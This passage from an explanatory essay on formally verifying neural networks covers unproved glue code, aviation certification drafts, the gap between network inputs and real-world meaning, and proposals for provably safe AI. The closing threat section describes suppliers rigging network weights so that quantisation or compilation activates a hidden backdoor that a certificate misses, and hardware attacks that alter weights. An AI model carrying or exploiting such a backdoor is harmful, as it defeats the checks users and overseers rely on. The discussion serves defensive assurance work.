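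The weak points are where proved and unproved parts meet. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate several computers and come with proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused them to return wrong results to users.

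For a neural network, the corresponding places are the exporter that writes the exchange file, the code that prepares the input and the code that acts on the output. Anthropic's missing tokens in 2025 came from the last of these. If the experience with conventional software carries over, a team that has proved a property of its network should spend most of its remaining testing time on these three places.

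### What aviation asks for

*EASA Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), separates the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Its second issue appeared in March 2024, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Under the guidance, developers verify the trained model, convert it, and then verify the converted version. They also have to show that conversion and optimisation preserve the properties they established earlier.

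This is almost exactly the problem of carrying a proof down to the deployed network, and it is encouraging that a regulator states it. But much of the evidence can come from tests instead of proofs. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) mentions critics who say that some of EASA's objectives can only be checked empirically and that others can't be checked at all.

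EASA is now turning its approach into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a general framework for AI that assists people or works alongside them, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still moving towards those specific requirements.

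The industry is writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies behind it, presented a draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They were then dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The web page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee responsible, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December.

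The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service. It also excludes any function whose failure could be worse than "major", the middle of aviation's five levels of severity. A network whose mistake could bring down an aircraft is therefore outside the standard, regardless of what has been proven about it.

The draft treats the hardware that runs the model as "random hardware", which suggests that engineers should handle its faults through failure rates. That works for particle strikes, but much less well for a defective multiplier that gets the same numbers wrong every time. The draft also leaves out information security, so a certified supplier could follow it fully without addressing hostile inputs or rigged weights. The committee has set up a separate group to work on security.

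### Going up: from numbers to the world

A proof can also fall short above the network. People care about speeds, switches and collisions, but a verifier can only prove things about lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap, which parallels the implementation gap below the network.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, illustrates it with a car that approaches another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the distance between them, v the speed at which the rear car is closing in, and B a fixed rate of braking. A car that brakes at B closes a further

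v² / (2B)

before it stops gaining on the car in front. If p is larger than this, the cars should never touch. The rear car has a neural network in charge of its brakes, and a proof that it is safe needs three steps:

1. For all input numbers that stand for a distance above v²/(2B), the network's output stands for braking at B or harder.
2. The software that converts sensor readings into the network's inputs, and its outputs into commands, preserves the meaning of those numbers. The property then holds in metres and seconds.
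3. A car that brakes in this way never hits the car in front, given the equations of motion.

Neural network verifiers prove only the first step, and the second can still fail. Suppose B is 5 metres per second squared and the closing speed is 20 metres per second, so the distance must be more than 20² / 10 = 40 metres. The software scales speeds from 0–50 metres per second onto the range from −1 to 1, so 20 becomes −0.2. A later update changes the speed range to 0–40, but nobody retrains the network. Now 20 becomes 0, the input that represented 25 metres per second when the network was trained.

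At 25 metres per second, the required distance is 62.5 metres. If the real distance is 50 metres, the car is in a situation that the proof was meant to cover. The theorem about the network is still true after the update, but the network receives numbers for a different situation, in which the car is already too close and the proof does not apply.

The third step can fail even if all the software is perfect. On an icy road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would then need 100 metres to stop. If it began braking from 50 metres away, it would crash even though its network behaved exactly as the engineers had proved it would.

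The conversion can also make a true property impossible to prove. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the software stores as 1 or 0. Verifiers handle ranges better than separate cases, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then find a counterexample at 0.97, an input the real system never receives. Checking the cases separately avoids this, but ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations.

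Vehicle, a specification language, lets engineers state a property in terms of the problem and include the conversions in it. It then passes the statement about number vectors to the verifier Marabou, and the rest of the proof to the proof assistant Agda. Komendantskaya says Vehicle needs connections to more provers, including ones that can handle the equations of motion.

Engineers can allow for known measurement errors by making the verified region larger. If a collision-avoidance rule should apply to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the sensor can be wrong by 100 feet, the proof should cover readings from 1,400 to 1,900 feet. A larger region doesn't help with errors that nobody has measured, such as the sensor mistaking a bird for an aircraft.

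Barwise described this problem in 1989. He thought program verification was in good shape because engineers understand computers well enough to model them. Proving that a whole system does its job in the world also requires a model of its surroundings and users, and he considered modeling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He noted that many so-called bugs are situations the designers failed to expect. Neural networks make this worse because people tend to use them where nobody can specify what the inputs will look like.

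### Could proofs make powerful AI safe?

Some researchers want to prove much more than the robustness of a classifier. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets safety requirements chosen by humans. They would build this rule into the hardware, so that chips would not run code without a valid proof. They are optimistic because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, and a small program that humans understand could check it. AI could also extract what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to reason about than billions of weights.

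The part about checking is convincing, and it already works on a small scale, as in Murray's AI-assisted proofs about rounding. Extraction is much further off, since Ladner and Althoff can compare a language model with a simplified replacement only one layer at a time. A chip that rejects unproved code can also have hardware faults, and a defective comparison circuit might cause it to accept a proof that it should have rejected.

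*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with a more careful claim. Each combines a mathematical model of how the world responds to the AI's actions, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee is always relative to the model, and it may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the braking example, a model that included ice on 1% of journeys could support a guarantee for the other 99%.

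This deals with Cohn's complaint, because the assumptions are part of the guarantee and anyone can inspect them, but they may still be false. The difficulty moves from the network to the model of the world, and nobody knows how to write such a model for a system that talks to millions of people. The proof also has to describe the deployed network, not only the version that uses exact real-number arithmetic.

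In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that our models and measurements of the physical world are too rough and incomplete to support strong guarantees about what an AI will do in it. At best, he expects guarantees about approximations that hold for short periods. Physical equipment also wears out and people can tamper with it, so a proof about a device would need repeated inspections to stay relevant.

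The production records support Dickson on that last point, since many of ByteDance's defective GPUs began giving wrong results only after months in service. But his argument is weaker against properties that concern only what the computer does. The theorem about the light switch covers the signals that leave the processor, so it doesn't depend on how light bulbs work. The same is true of a rule such as "this program never sends a command without a valid signature", which could be useful for AI safety. His argument is strongest against specifications like "no human comes to harm", where the difficult part is everything outside the computer.

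A more modest position is that a proof about the idealised system is good evidence but not a guarantee. Murray and van Oorschot quote Herley and van Oorschot as saying that a formal guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on the assumptions. Someone with a certificate for a network no longer needs to wonder whether an untested image nearby fools the real-number function, and can focus on the rounding, the compiler and the chips.

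That seems right for a network whose makers did not intend to deceive anyone. Murray's search of ordinary images found no false certificates for such networks in 32-bit arithmetic, so the certificates correctly predicted what the running program would do. For a rigged network like those Szász and colleagues built, the same certificate is almost no evidence of how the program will behave. The strength of a proof as evidence therefore depends on who might be trying to make it misleading.

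### Matching the proof to the threat

The table sets out what each use seems to require at each level. It assumes that the property itself is one worth having.

| Threat | Conversions and model of the world | Rounding | Quantised and compiled program | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | Thorough tests, including unusual conditions | Tests, if margins are large | Tests of the exact program in use | Monitoring and a measured fault rate |
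| Hostile input | Proof for everything the attacker can send | Proven bound | Proof, or a proven limit on the change in scores | Checks on different kinds of chip |
| Untrusted supplier | Property and conversions chosen by the customer | Proven bound for the supplied weights | Proof about the exact version in use | Same as for accidental error |
| Hardware attack | Same as for accidental error | Same as for accidental error | Regular checks that the weights in memory have not changed | Proof for every fault the attacker can cause |

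Accidents are the easiest case because no attacker is searching for a weak spot, so a proof about the real-number network and a comfortable margin provide much of the assurance needed. The compiled program deserves most of the attention, because a large margin does not protect against a compiler bug. An operator with many machines also needs to monitor the hardware.

Even very rare failures matter when inputs are hostile, because an attacker can search for them. Proven bounds on rounding are available for small networks, but useful bounds for 16-bit arithmetic are not yet available. An attacker who knew about a particular defective chip could choose inputs that trigger the defect, though this would take unusual inside knowledge. The conversions also need care, because a proof that covers small changes to pixels does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which a real attacker would probably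 use.

An untrusted supplier poses a greater risk, because it may design the weights to exploit whatever the proof leaves out. Quantisation or compilation can activate a hidden backdoor, so the proof must cover the network after both steps, with bounds that hold for any order of operations the software might use. The customer should also write the property to be proven, because a supplier could choose one that is true but irrelevant. Similarly, Viper's first proof was true but did not show that the chip could add.

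Someone who attacks the hardware can change the weights after the verifier has read them. Proofs like BFAVerifier's allow for such changes, but only in one parameter at a time. Comparing the weights in memory with a stored fingerprint at regular intervals takes less computation, but a change can go undetected until the next check, and the comparison doesn't detect a flipped bit in an intermediate result. For most operators, the sensible first step is probably to turn on error-correcting memory and avoid sharing the GPU with untrusted users.
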